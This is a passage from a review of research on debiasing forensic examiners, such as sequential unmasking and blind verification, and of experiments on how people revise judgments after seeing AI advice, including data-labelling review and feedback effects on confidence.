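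- Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes an examiner towards one conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning varies from one examiner to another.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the examiner's task.

Examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that for a pathologist this means examining the body first and considering other relevant information later.

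*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each property, explains the ratings and notes how to limit any harm. Objectivity and relevance are scored as subjectivity and irrelevance, so a high score is always a reason to delay or withhold the information.

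They used the FBI's Mayfield error as their worked example. The ratings below are the ones they suggest for each general type of information, matched here to the facts of that case:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What the laboratory could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crime-scene print | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and record it before anything else |
| The computer's ranking of candidates | 4 | 4 | 3 | Hide it until the examiner has compared the candidates |
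| Mayfield's own print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show it only after the first analysis |
| Mayfield's background and place on an FBI watch list | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |
| The first examiner's conclusion, when a second examiner verifies it | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it |

Mayfield's print and his background can bias an examiner equally, but the examiner can't do the job without the print. The laboratory therefore delays relevant information and removes irrelevant information. Limiting the influence of the candidate ranking takes more work. One analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and a second compares them in random order. The second analyst may then look at the ranking and scores, but must document and justify any change of mind.

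The case is a convenient example because everybody now knows which information caused the error. In a new case, two people might rate the same fact differently, and a very poor print could score 5 for subjectivity instead of 3. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could bar any information above a cut-off score, but do not say what that score should be. Whoever fills in the worksheet has to read the information first, so the worksheet protects the examiner best when a case manager completes it. The paper bases its ratings on published bias experiments and does not test whether examiners who use the worksheet make fewer errors.

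### A direct test of the order

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested whether changing the order of information reduces bias. Their 308 participants, mostly people with no experience of assessing offenders, learned to use a scale that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, then applied it to a fictional man who had raped a colleague. His correct score indicated a below-average risk. Some participants also read facts that the scale does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, which made him seem more dangerous.

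One group never saw these irrelevant facts, a second saw them before using the scale, and a third saw them after using it but before giving a final assessment. In the first group, 48 percent departed from the scale's result, almost always upwards, compared with 76 percent in the second and 72 percent in the third.

Withholding the facts made a clear difference, but delaying them made almost none. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it helped. That ratio fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded the quarter of participants who had scored the scale wrongly, so a small benefit remains possible.

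Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant facts completely. They also noted that the researchers had told every participant the correct score before the final assessment, which doesn't happen in practice. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied that psychologists who assess offenders often have wide freedom to decide what is relevant, and that German law requires them to consider the individual case. They added that giving everyone the correct score ensured that all participants started from the same point. They agreed that researchers should test experts, and that the other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting changes, still needed evaluation.

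The objection about the score seems stronger than the reply suggests. Sequencing should mainly protect the first step, but the researchers corrected any mistakes in that step before measuring the result. Their figures suggest that sequencing may have helped there. About 79 percent of the participants who used the scale before seeing any irrelevant facts scored it correctly (165 of 209), compared with 68 percent of those who saw the facts first (67 of 99). This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not plan the comparison and the second group also had more to read.

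A fingerprint examiner never needs to learn about a confession, so a laboratory can withhold it permanently and get the benefit that the first group had. If someone will eventually see the information, this experiment gives little reason to think that recording an earlier step will protect their final judgment.

### Evidence line-ups and blind verification

An examiner who receives one crime-scene print and one suspect's print can easily guess which answer the police expect. In an evidence line-up, the examiner instead receives the suspect's sample among samples from other people. Quigley-McBride and colleagues lower their rating of a reference sample's biasing power from 4 to 2 when it comes in a line-up, because experiments found that line-ups made people answer more conservatively. This change in criterion should produce fewer false matches but could also produce more missed ones.

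Blind verification applies the same principle to the second examiner. The Houston Forensic Science Center normally lets a firearms verifier read the first examiner's notes and conclusions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the center's blind version, which hides both from the verifier. A manager records the two conclusions, and the examiners then meet to discuss any difference. If they can't agree, a third examiner analyses the evidence independently.

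Eight of the first 40 blind verifications led to such a discussion, and none needed a third examiner. That is a lot of disagreement for work that colleagues might otherwise have simply confirmed. But the laboratory published no comparable figure for its ordinary verifications, and the examiners knew when a verification was blind. The discussion is also not blind, so a junior examiner could still give way to a senior one.

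A European field study compared blind and informed verification on real firearms cases. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call it the only empirical study of verification in that field. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times as high when the second did not know the first's conclusion. For example, if informed verifiers disagreed in 5 of every 100 cases, blind ones would disagree in about 21. The gap was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which suggests that some informed verifiers deferred to rank.

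Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study can't show that blind verifiers caught more errors, and some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the second examiner. The study does show that agreement between examiners means much less when the second one knows what the first decided. Verifiers in the experiment by Langenburg and colleagues were more cautious, which is evidence against this, but they were taking a test, not checking a colleague's casework.

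*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) estimates how many errors a blind second examination would catch. Examiners wrongly excluded 8.8 percent of the matching pairs they compared. Independent examiners would have disagreed with about 81 percent of those errors and repeated the other 19 percent. If the errors had been unrelated, a second examiner would have repeated only around 9 percent. Some pairs probably mislead many examiners in the same way, and a blind check offers less protection on those.

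This figure comes from comparing separate examinations, not from a verification programme, and it applies only if laboratories verify exclusions as well as matches. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* adds that examiners in studies of this kind know researchers are testing them, and usually see better prints than crime scenes provide.

Two errors show what can happen without blinding. In Rhode Island in 2024, three examiners concluded that one gun had fired cartridge cases that in fact could not have come from the same gun. According to Scientific American, the marks were visibly different, with rounded corners on one and square corners on the other, and non-blind verification compounded the error. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 proficiency test in which an examiner wrongly matched bullets and a colleague who knew the examiner's answer agreed without further discussion.

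### Blind test cases

A blind test case is a made-up case that a laboratory slips into its normal work so that examiners treat it as real. It measures how often examiners are right under ordinary conditions, but does not itself remove bias. Laboratories need this measurement before they can tell whether the other safeguards help.

Most laboratories rely on tests that examiners know are tests. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories received both known tests and test samples they believed were real. They made more false matches and missed more true ones on the samples they believed were real. Commercial tests can also be too easy. Scurich and Albright report that the president of a major supplier acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

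Houston began its programme in 2015. By the end of 2018 its quality staff had submitted 973 blind samples, including blind verifications, and the laboratory had completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 of the 861 completed test cases that were not verifications, or about 6 percent. They spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner correctly identified a test because the gun, which she had never examined before, "smelled familiar". The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This made them very alert to the programme and may also have made them more careful with real cases.

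All 901 results were satisfactory by the laboratory's own standards, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Staff who looked for fingerprints on an object could pass without finding any, as long as they used the right techniques in the right order. In firearms, only 25 test cases were completed, and even with no errors in 25 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11 percent. Houston has since completed more tests in some areas, and CSAFE (2025) describes a two-year set of 144 blind cases containing 376 fingerprints. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, describe a smaller Dutch programme in which police submitted 21 invented cases in 2015 and 2016, leading to 53 conclusions.

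### Objections and replies

Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, objected to the 2008 proposal. He argued that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA work, so laboratories could adopt the whole procedure and still not know whether it had done any good. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed more research, but replied that it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to an effect psychologists find almost everywhere.

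Brent Ostrum then checked the studies they had cited and found that several had tested only students. One study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. Later research partly addresses Ostrum's objection, because most of the studies in Cooper and Meterko's 2019 review included practising examiners. Wells's objection remains unaddressed, because evidence that bias exists does not show that a particular procedure reduces it.

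Cost is a more practical obstacle, though Houston's figures suggest that staff time matters more than materials. In 2018 the laboratory spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests, nearly all of it on blood samples for toxicology, and about $28,000 on the ordinary external tests it still had to buy. The blind firearms tests cost nothing. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Blind verification and shuffled search lists also take up a second examiner's time, which could delay cases in a laboratory with a backlog. Limiting these measures to difficult or serious cases would reduce the delay, but someone would have to choose the cases without revealing why.

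An examiner who has committed to a first reading may find it hard to abandon, even when the reference sample exposes a mistake. Strict limits on changes would make this worse, which is why Dror and colleagues reject a total ban on them. The available evidence suggests that people are quite willing to depart from an initial result. Ulery's examiners often changed their markings after recording them, and most of Oberlader and Verschuere's participants departed from the scale's result. However, neither group had announced a final conclusion of their own.

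The paperwork could also make experts more persuasive than it should. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to limit bias. They see this as a benefit, which it would be if the procedures made the testimony more reliable. But a laboratory could gain that credibility by completing a worksheet whose effect on accuracy nobody has measured.

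### Use by laboratories and regulators

According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards a linear approach after the Mayfield error, at least partly because the inspector general had criticised its circular reasoning. The police fingerprint unit that Gibb and Riemen describe removes irrelevant information before an examiner opens a case, and shows the examiner the reference print only after the analysis is complete. The unit was also considering hiding the computer's scores and shuffling its candidates, but wanted more research first. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used LSU, but that few had published accounts that others could copy.

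Costa Rica's forensic science department tried training, LSU and blind tests together in its questioned documents section, as a foundation for wider use. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the results, it said that very few laboratories had successfully introduced significant measures against bias.

Official bodies have mostly recommended these safeguards without requiring them. The US National Academy of Sciences called for blind proficiency tests in 2009, and a national commission adopted a document in 2015 on limiting analysis to task-relevant information. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Report of the Ombudsperson* (2024) found that most laboratories still ran no blind tests, although about 26 percent of federal publicly funded ones did. It advised the state's own laboratory only to investigate the idea. Non-blind verification was still widespread in June 2026, when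 Scurich and Albright urged laboratories to abandon it and called for research into how well blind verification works.

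## Experiments in which people judge first and then see the AI's answer

Sequential unmasking relies on the idea that a judgment is harder to sway once someone has recorded it. Researchers who study AI advice have tested this idea by having people answer a question, showing them an AI's answer and letting them change their own. In some of these experiments people kept nearly all their first answers, and in others they gave way to the AI in most disagreements. Whether the changes helped depended on how accurate the AI was and whether people could tell when it was wrong.

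### Measuring how far people move

Many of the experiments follow a design called the judge-advisor system, which dates from the 1990s. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version. Participants read a profile of someone, make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence. They then see an AI's prediction with an explanation and make a final prediction. Without the first prediction, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant adopted the AI's mistake or would have made the same mistake alone.

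When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, an AI estimates 40 percent, and the pathologist settles on 26 percent. The weight of advice is (26 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved their estimate away from it.

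*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3. A weight of 0.5 would generally be more rational if the advice is independent and well meant, because the errors in two independent estimates partly cancel out. AI advice may carry more weight than human advice. In one study the paper cites, family doctors who estimated patients' cancer risk gave an AI's estimate an average weight of 0.54.

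The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway to the AI's answer, but also if half the people ignore the AI and half copy it. The weight is undefined when the AI's answer equals the person's first answer, because the formula's denominator is zero. A high weight isn't necessarily bad, since copying the AI is the best response when it is right.

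For yes-or-no answers, two proportions tell us more:

- The overturn rate is the share of correct first answers that people abandon when the AI gives a wrong one.
- The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI gives the right one.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the more common terms over-reliance, for accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice. These definitions don't require a first answer, so they can include people who were already wrong before seeing the AI's advice.

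### Judging first or seeing the AI at once

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

The judge-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised only about 5 percent of the answers the AI disagreed with. The AI had more influence on the group that saw its answers at once. It flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 percent. Radiologists in the at-once group reported a finding 20 percent of the time just below that level and 48 percent just above it. In the judge-first group, the rates were 25 and 40 percent. The judge-first group had settled most of its answers before seeing any flags, so most of its 15-point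 rise probably reflects the findings themselves. The flags may explain the additional 13 points in the at-once group's 28-point rise.

Judging first preserved wrong answers as well as right ones. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree about the truth, the judge-first group was right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62 percent for the at-once group. When the AI was right, the judge-first group was right slightly less often, at 94 percent against 96. If these differences are real, judging first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, because it gains four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right. This AI was wrong on about 6 percent of findings overall. With only 19 radiologists, both differences could easily be chance, but the calculation shows why a more independent reviewer may be less accurate.

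In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 online participants with a simulated AI that was right three quarters of the time. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in pictures of meals. On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with only 8 percent for people who saw its answer immediately.

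Three other designs were meant to make people think harder. One made them answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reached 27 percent, with no significant differences between them. If answering first did about as well as the other two, people still lost nearly half of the right answers they could have found on their own. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the three designs did no better than showing the answer at once.

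Those experiments used image classifiers or a simulated AI. More recent ones have mostly used language models, and in them judging first seems to limit the AI's influence less than in the earlier ones. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People without AI got 33.0 percent right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8 percent. Those who first had a chance to answer alone got 38.5 percent right on that attempt and 66.7 percent once they could consult ChatGPT.

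Answering first made people use the AI more. They sent an average of 1.33 prompts, compared with 0.63 in the group that had access from the start, perhaps because trying the puzzle showed them that it was hard. In the radiology study the AI's answers were one click away and covered every finding, whereas here people had to decide which questions to ask. Answering first may therefore make people less influenced by advice they see anyway, but more likely to seek advice they have to request. Because ChatGPT's responses were always correct, this experiment can't show how often people would have abandoned a right answer.

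Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors who assessed the case first scored an average of 75 percent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterwards. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The overall difference between the two groups was not significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

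The order also affected the AI. Doctors who went first had to paste their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The sample had only 29 cases for each order, but the gap is very large. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was instructed to disregard them.

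### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Rosbach's team ran one of the few experiments that count both kinds of change by specialists. The team asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the team counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold.

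Experts made 560 estimates with the AI, and 67 of them crossed that line to agree with it. Of those 67 changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports the 38 out of 560 as a 7 percent rate of automation bias. The overturn rate must be higher, because the 560 include many estimates that were wrong to begin with and many on which the AI was right.

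The AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the changes that followed the AI across the 25 percent line did more harm than good, and a laboratory that tracked only the average error would have missed this.

Other medical studies found a much better balance between errors corrected and correct answers lost. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists working with the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 brain MRI cases, and 104 of the changes were right. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments of images from inside the ear, in which clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. Physicians in *Diagnostic Performance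 of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* corrected 435 errors and changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

| Study | Judgments | Wrong first answers repaired | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | 29 | 38 |
| *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* | 500 | 104 of 114 (91%) | 24 of 386 (6%) |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | 1,300 | 384 | 46 |
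| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* | 1,680 | 435 of 872 (50%) | 0 of 808 |

The percentages in the table include cases in which the AI supported the first answer or was wrong in a different way, so they are not overturn and repair rates. The MRI figures are also based on the assumption that every wrong change replaced a correct diagnosis.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency decisions, comes closer to measuring the two rates, though its numbers are small. In about 31 cases, participants who had chosen the right answer then saw a wrong recommendation, and they switched to a wrong answer in at most two. Participants who had chosen a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation switched to the right answer roughly a fifth of the time. People in a hurry seem to have mostly kept their first answer, whether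 or not it was right.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged before seeing the AI's answer then improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. Eleven of those 12 scores fell by only one point out of a possible four. On this evidence, the AI improved many more judgments than it worsened in most of the medical studies. The exception is the tumour estimates, where the AI was often badly wrong.

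### How much of the change the AI caused

People who look at something twice sometimes change their minds without any advice. In the ear study, for example, clinicians changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the correct answer in 33 of those cases, so its disagreement can explain at most the other 13.

Something similar happened in the study of emergency decisions. After correct recommendations, participants changed from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times, and changed to a wrong answer another 15 times. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet, experts were more likely than non-experts to drop a correct answer that the AI had supported. Ordinary inconsistency is the simpler explanation, though perhaps some experts distrusted the AI so much that its agreement made them doubt themselves.

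A control group that judges the same cases twice without AI would separate the two causes. The tumour experiment had no such group, so we can't tell how many of the 67 estimates would have crossed the line anyway. One of its measures of reliance, an adjusted weight of advice, also ignores the direction of a change. If an expert says 20, sees the AI's 40 and then says 15, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.25 because the expert moved away from the AI. The adjusted measure gives about +0.17, as if the expert had partly followed the advice. A separate statistical model in the paper accounts for direction. It gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate 0.55, which is better evidence that the AI had an effect.

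*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which doctors could see the AI's suggestions with consultations in which the suggestions were hidden, although the doctors did not judge first. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) if it was visible and 19 of 47 (40 percent) if it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors and AI systems find some of the same cases hard and make some of the same mistakes, so without the hidden condition, researchers could have attributed all 57 percent to the AI's influence.

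Readers can reasonably be just as suspicious of very clean results. Even fingerprint examiners sometimes change their conclusions when they re-examine the same evidence, yet the physicians in the study of rare orthopaedic diseases changed none of their 808 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. Something about that task probably made them unlikely to abandon a correct answer, perhaps because a doctor who recognises a rare disease is very sure of it.

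### When a first answer holds

People can still change their answers after seeing the AI's, even when they have recorded their own first. When the AI disagreed, the veterinary radiologists revised about 5 percent of their answers, while the clinicians in the ear study accepted the AI's diagnosis 79 percent of the time. The tasks, the AI systems and the people all differed, so we can't say exactly what caused the gap. Effort may be part of the reason, since the radiologists had to reopen a long list of findings for every dog. Several studies do point to conditions that make people more or less likely to change their answers.

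Whether people switch to the AI's answer depends partly on how sure they were of their own. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting AI answer were 42 percent lower. Participants got 37.0 percent right alone and 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answers. Adding an explanation from the AI did not help, as they then got 48.8 percent right. They would probably have done much better by copying the AI every time, so in this study they kept their first answers too often.

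Experienced people also tend to resist the AI's answer more. In the ear study, professors accepted 66 percent of the diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with about 82 percent for doctors in training. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, likewise found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. But when the professors in the ear study rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right only 42 percent of the time.

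Rosbach and colleagues gave experts a 10-second countdown on half of the images, and the experts relied on the AI more on those images. They did not change correct answers to wrong ones more often under the countdown, but when they made such a change, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the countdown.

Who is watching can also affect how much people rely on the AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They relied on the AI less when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14 percent of the recommendations that other workers accepted. Workers may not want to look as if they need help. In an organisation where managers expect staff to agree with the software, being watched could have the opposite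 effect.

The legal evidence mostly shows small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a 2019 experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed only 7 percent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. They also describe a field trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but the trial detected no difference in the number of errors between these judges and those without it. The judges had the recommendation while they decided, not afterwards, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about treating agreement as influence, because a judge who follows a recommendation might have made the same decision without it.

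Forensic comparison seems to lack an equivalent experiment with AI. The closest evidence is still the study of reordered fingerprint search lists.

People in these experiments knew they could revise their first answers, so they may be less likely to change a decision they have already signed and sent. People might also put less effort into a first answer if they know an AI will check it (an anticipation effect). Two comparisons show no sign of this. The puzzle-solvers in the experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues did slightly better on their first attempt than people who did not expect to see an AI's answer. The doctors studied by Everett and colleagues scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's analysis, compared with 74 percent for doctors in an earlier study who diagnosed the same cases without AI. But these sessions were short, and participants knew that researchers were testing them.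 Staff who have worked with a reliable AI checker for a year might behave differently.

### People who label data for AI systems

AI developers pay people to label data, for example by marking whether a comment is abusive or whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Developers use these labels to train models, or as the correct answers when they test a model. To find mistakes cheaply, a developer can run a model over the finished labels and ask people to look again wherever the model's answer differs. This is a post-hoc AI review of completed judgments.

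None of the experiments above tested labellers in this position, but arithmetic shows what could go wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 items that each have two possible answers. The people are right on 900, the AI is right on 800, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 720 items and both are wrong on 20, so they disagree on the other 260. The people are right on 180 of those and the AI on 80.

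If the labellers see every disagreement and adopt the AI's answer in half of them, regardless of which answer is right, they correct 40 of their own mistakes but replace 90 correct labels with wrong ones.

| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which people and the AI agree | 740 | 870 |
| Items that people label correctly | 900 | 850 |
| Items on which both are wrong | 20 | 110 |
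| AI mistakes that the human labels contradict | 180 | 90 |

After the review, the human labels match the AI's on 130 more items, but 50 fewer of them are correct. If the developer treats the revised labels as the truth, the AI appears to be 87 percent accurate, although it is really 80 percent accurate. It would have scored 74 percent against the original labels, so the review replaces an underestimate with an overestimate. A new model trained on the revised labels would also learn from 150 wrong ones, 110 of which repeat the old model's mistakes.

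If people are right on a share h of items with two possible answers and the AI on a share a, and people adopt the AI's answer in a share s of disagreements regardless of which answer is right, their new accuracy is h + s(a − h). Here that is 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = 0.85. The formula holds whether or not the errors are independent. It implies that when people can't tell good corrections from bad ones, their accuracy moves towards the AI's.

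Labellers gain from a less accurate AI only if they are selective about when they accept its answer. In the example, they have 180 chances to lose a correct label and only 80 to fix a wrong one, so they would have to accept the AI's answer more than 2.25 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. The medical studies suggest that experts can sometimes be that selective, but a labeller who spends a few seconds on each item may not be.

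If the AI is more accurate than the people, the same behaviour improves the labels. If the earlier figures are swapped, so that people are right on 800 items and the AI on 900, agreement still rises from 740 to 870, but human accuracy now rises from 800 to 850. A manager therefore can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether the review has improved or damaged the labels. Even in this better case, the number of AI mistakes that the human labels contradict falls by half, from 80 to 40, which is a serious loss if the developer wanted the labels to find the AI's mistakes.

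Agreement would rise even if labellers ignored the AI's answer. When an item has only two possible answers, a labeller who disagrees with the AI and then changes their answer will match the AI. If labellers reversed 10 percent of the answers they reviewed, 26 of the 260 disagreements would become agreements. Labellers don't review the 740 agreements, so no reversals there would offset the increase. Those agreements include the 20 items that both the labeller and the AI got wrong, which would stay wrong.

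*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) shows how to build reference labels that avoid this problem. It tests an AI assistant that checks whether a debt collector's court filings meet legal requirements. For each of 188 Los Angeles cases, three research assistants independently checked the filings against written guidelines, and the majority answer became the reference label. The researchers then asked 66 law students to review cases from the same set, some with the AI assistant and some without. Accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant. The annotators had not revised their labels to settle disagreements with the AI, so the gain can't have come from labels that had moved towards its answers.

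## Effects on confidence, memory and later judgments

An AI review can leave every recorded decision unchanged and still affect the people who made them. Someone who learns that the AI agreed with them may later remember being more confident than they were, and someone who has seen many of its corrections may judge the next case differently. The evidence about memory comes mainly from research on eyewitnesses, who usually got their feedback from a person. Experiments with AI mostly test how its answers influence people's judgments in later cases.

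### Witnesses who hear that they chose correctly

In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to pick him out of a set of photographs. He was not in the set, so all 352 witnesses chose the wrong person. Some were then told "Good, you identified the suspect", some were told that the suspect was someone else, and the rest were told nothing. Those who heard the praise later reported having been more certain, had a better view and chosen faster. The praise could not have changed any of these things, because it came after the video and the choice.

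Eyewitnesses who are told they identified the right person tend to remember having been more certain of their choice than those who are told nothing. Psychologists call this the post-identification feedback effect. A likely explanation is that witnesses rarely consider exactly how certain they are while choosing. They work it out when asked, and by then the feedback has led them to believe they were right.

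*The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined the results of 20 published articles with about 7,000 participants. Confirming feedback raised witnesses' ratings of how good their view was by 0.58 standard deviations and of how much attention they paid by 0.48. A difference of 0.58 means that a typical witness who received confirming feedback rated their view higher than about 72 percent of those who received no feedback.

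An earlier meta-analysis, *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), also found large effects of feedback on witnesses' reported certainty, view and attention. The effects were smaller for more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in view, and when feedback told witnesses that they were wrong. If AI review works in the same way, agreement may distort people's memory of a judgment more than disagreement does. An organisation that studied only the decisions its software had flagged would miss the effect of agreement.

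Delaying feedback probably doesn't weaken its effect much. The US National Science Foundation reports that the effect was no weaker when witnesses got the feedback 48 hours later.

Recording witnesses' confidence before giving them feedback partly protects their later answers from its influence. In their second experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked some witnesses how certain they were before giving any feedback. The feedback influenced those witnesses less but still had large effects on some of their answers. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* describes a similar test with 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom, who answered questions before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler (someone in the line-up who is not a suspect). Before the feedback, several of their answers reliably distinguished witnesses who had picked the suspect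 from those who had picked a filler, but the answers shifted once the witnesses knew whom they had picked.

The early record therefore doesn't stop people's memories from changing, but it preserves an answer that the feedback could not have influenced. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that courts should distinguish a witness's confidence at the first identification from later confidence, rather than disregard both. The supreme courts of New Jersey and Oregon have drawn on this research in deciding when to trust witnesses' reports about themselves. The Oregon court warned that feedback could "increase the appearance of reliability without increasing reliability itself".

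An organisation that uses AI review could easily create the same problem. If a benefits agency asks its judges how clear a case was only after telling them that the software found no errors, their answers will partly reflect that finding. Inflated confidence could also make the judges less willing to change their decisions when the software later disagrees.

Hindsight bias is a related distortion, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a supervisor who reads an AI's correct flag may think the error was obvious, even though it was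 hard to see at the time. An AI's answer is only an opinion, so it should have this effect only if people treat it as the truth.

### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

An AI can change people's confidence without changing how well they judge. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people in the United States to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they always recorded their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, and its average stated confidence was also about 80 percent.

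The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations in the middle stage. In the last stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants were right about 64 percent of the time, with no detectable change in accuracy between stages. Someone with that accuracy would become better calibrated by moving towards 80 percent confidence if they had started at 90 percent, but worse calibrated if they had started at 65 percent.

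For a third of the participants, the AI's prediction automatically became the final decision, much as in a binding review. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence shifts between these participants, who had nothing to revise, and the others. The experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout, so practice may explain part of the shift. Among people who learned after each prediction whether it was correct, the shift was smaller and no longer significant in the last stage.

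### First answers that drift

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people pick up an AI's bias even when they always answer first. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. Participants judged 150 sets alone, then 300 more in which they saw an AI's answer after giving their own and could change theirs. The AI had been trained on the answers of earlier participants, who called 53 percent of the sets sad, and it exaggerated their bias, calling 65 percent sad.

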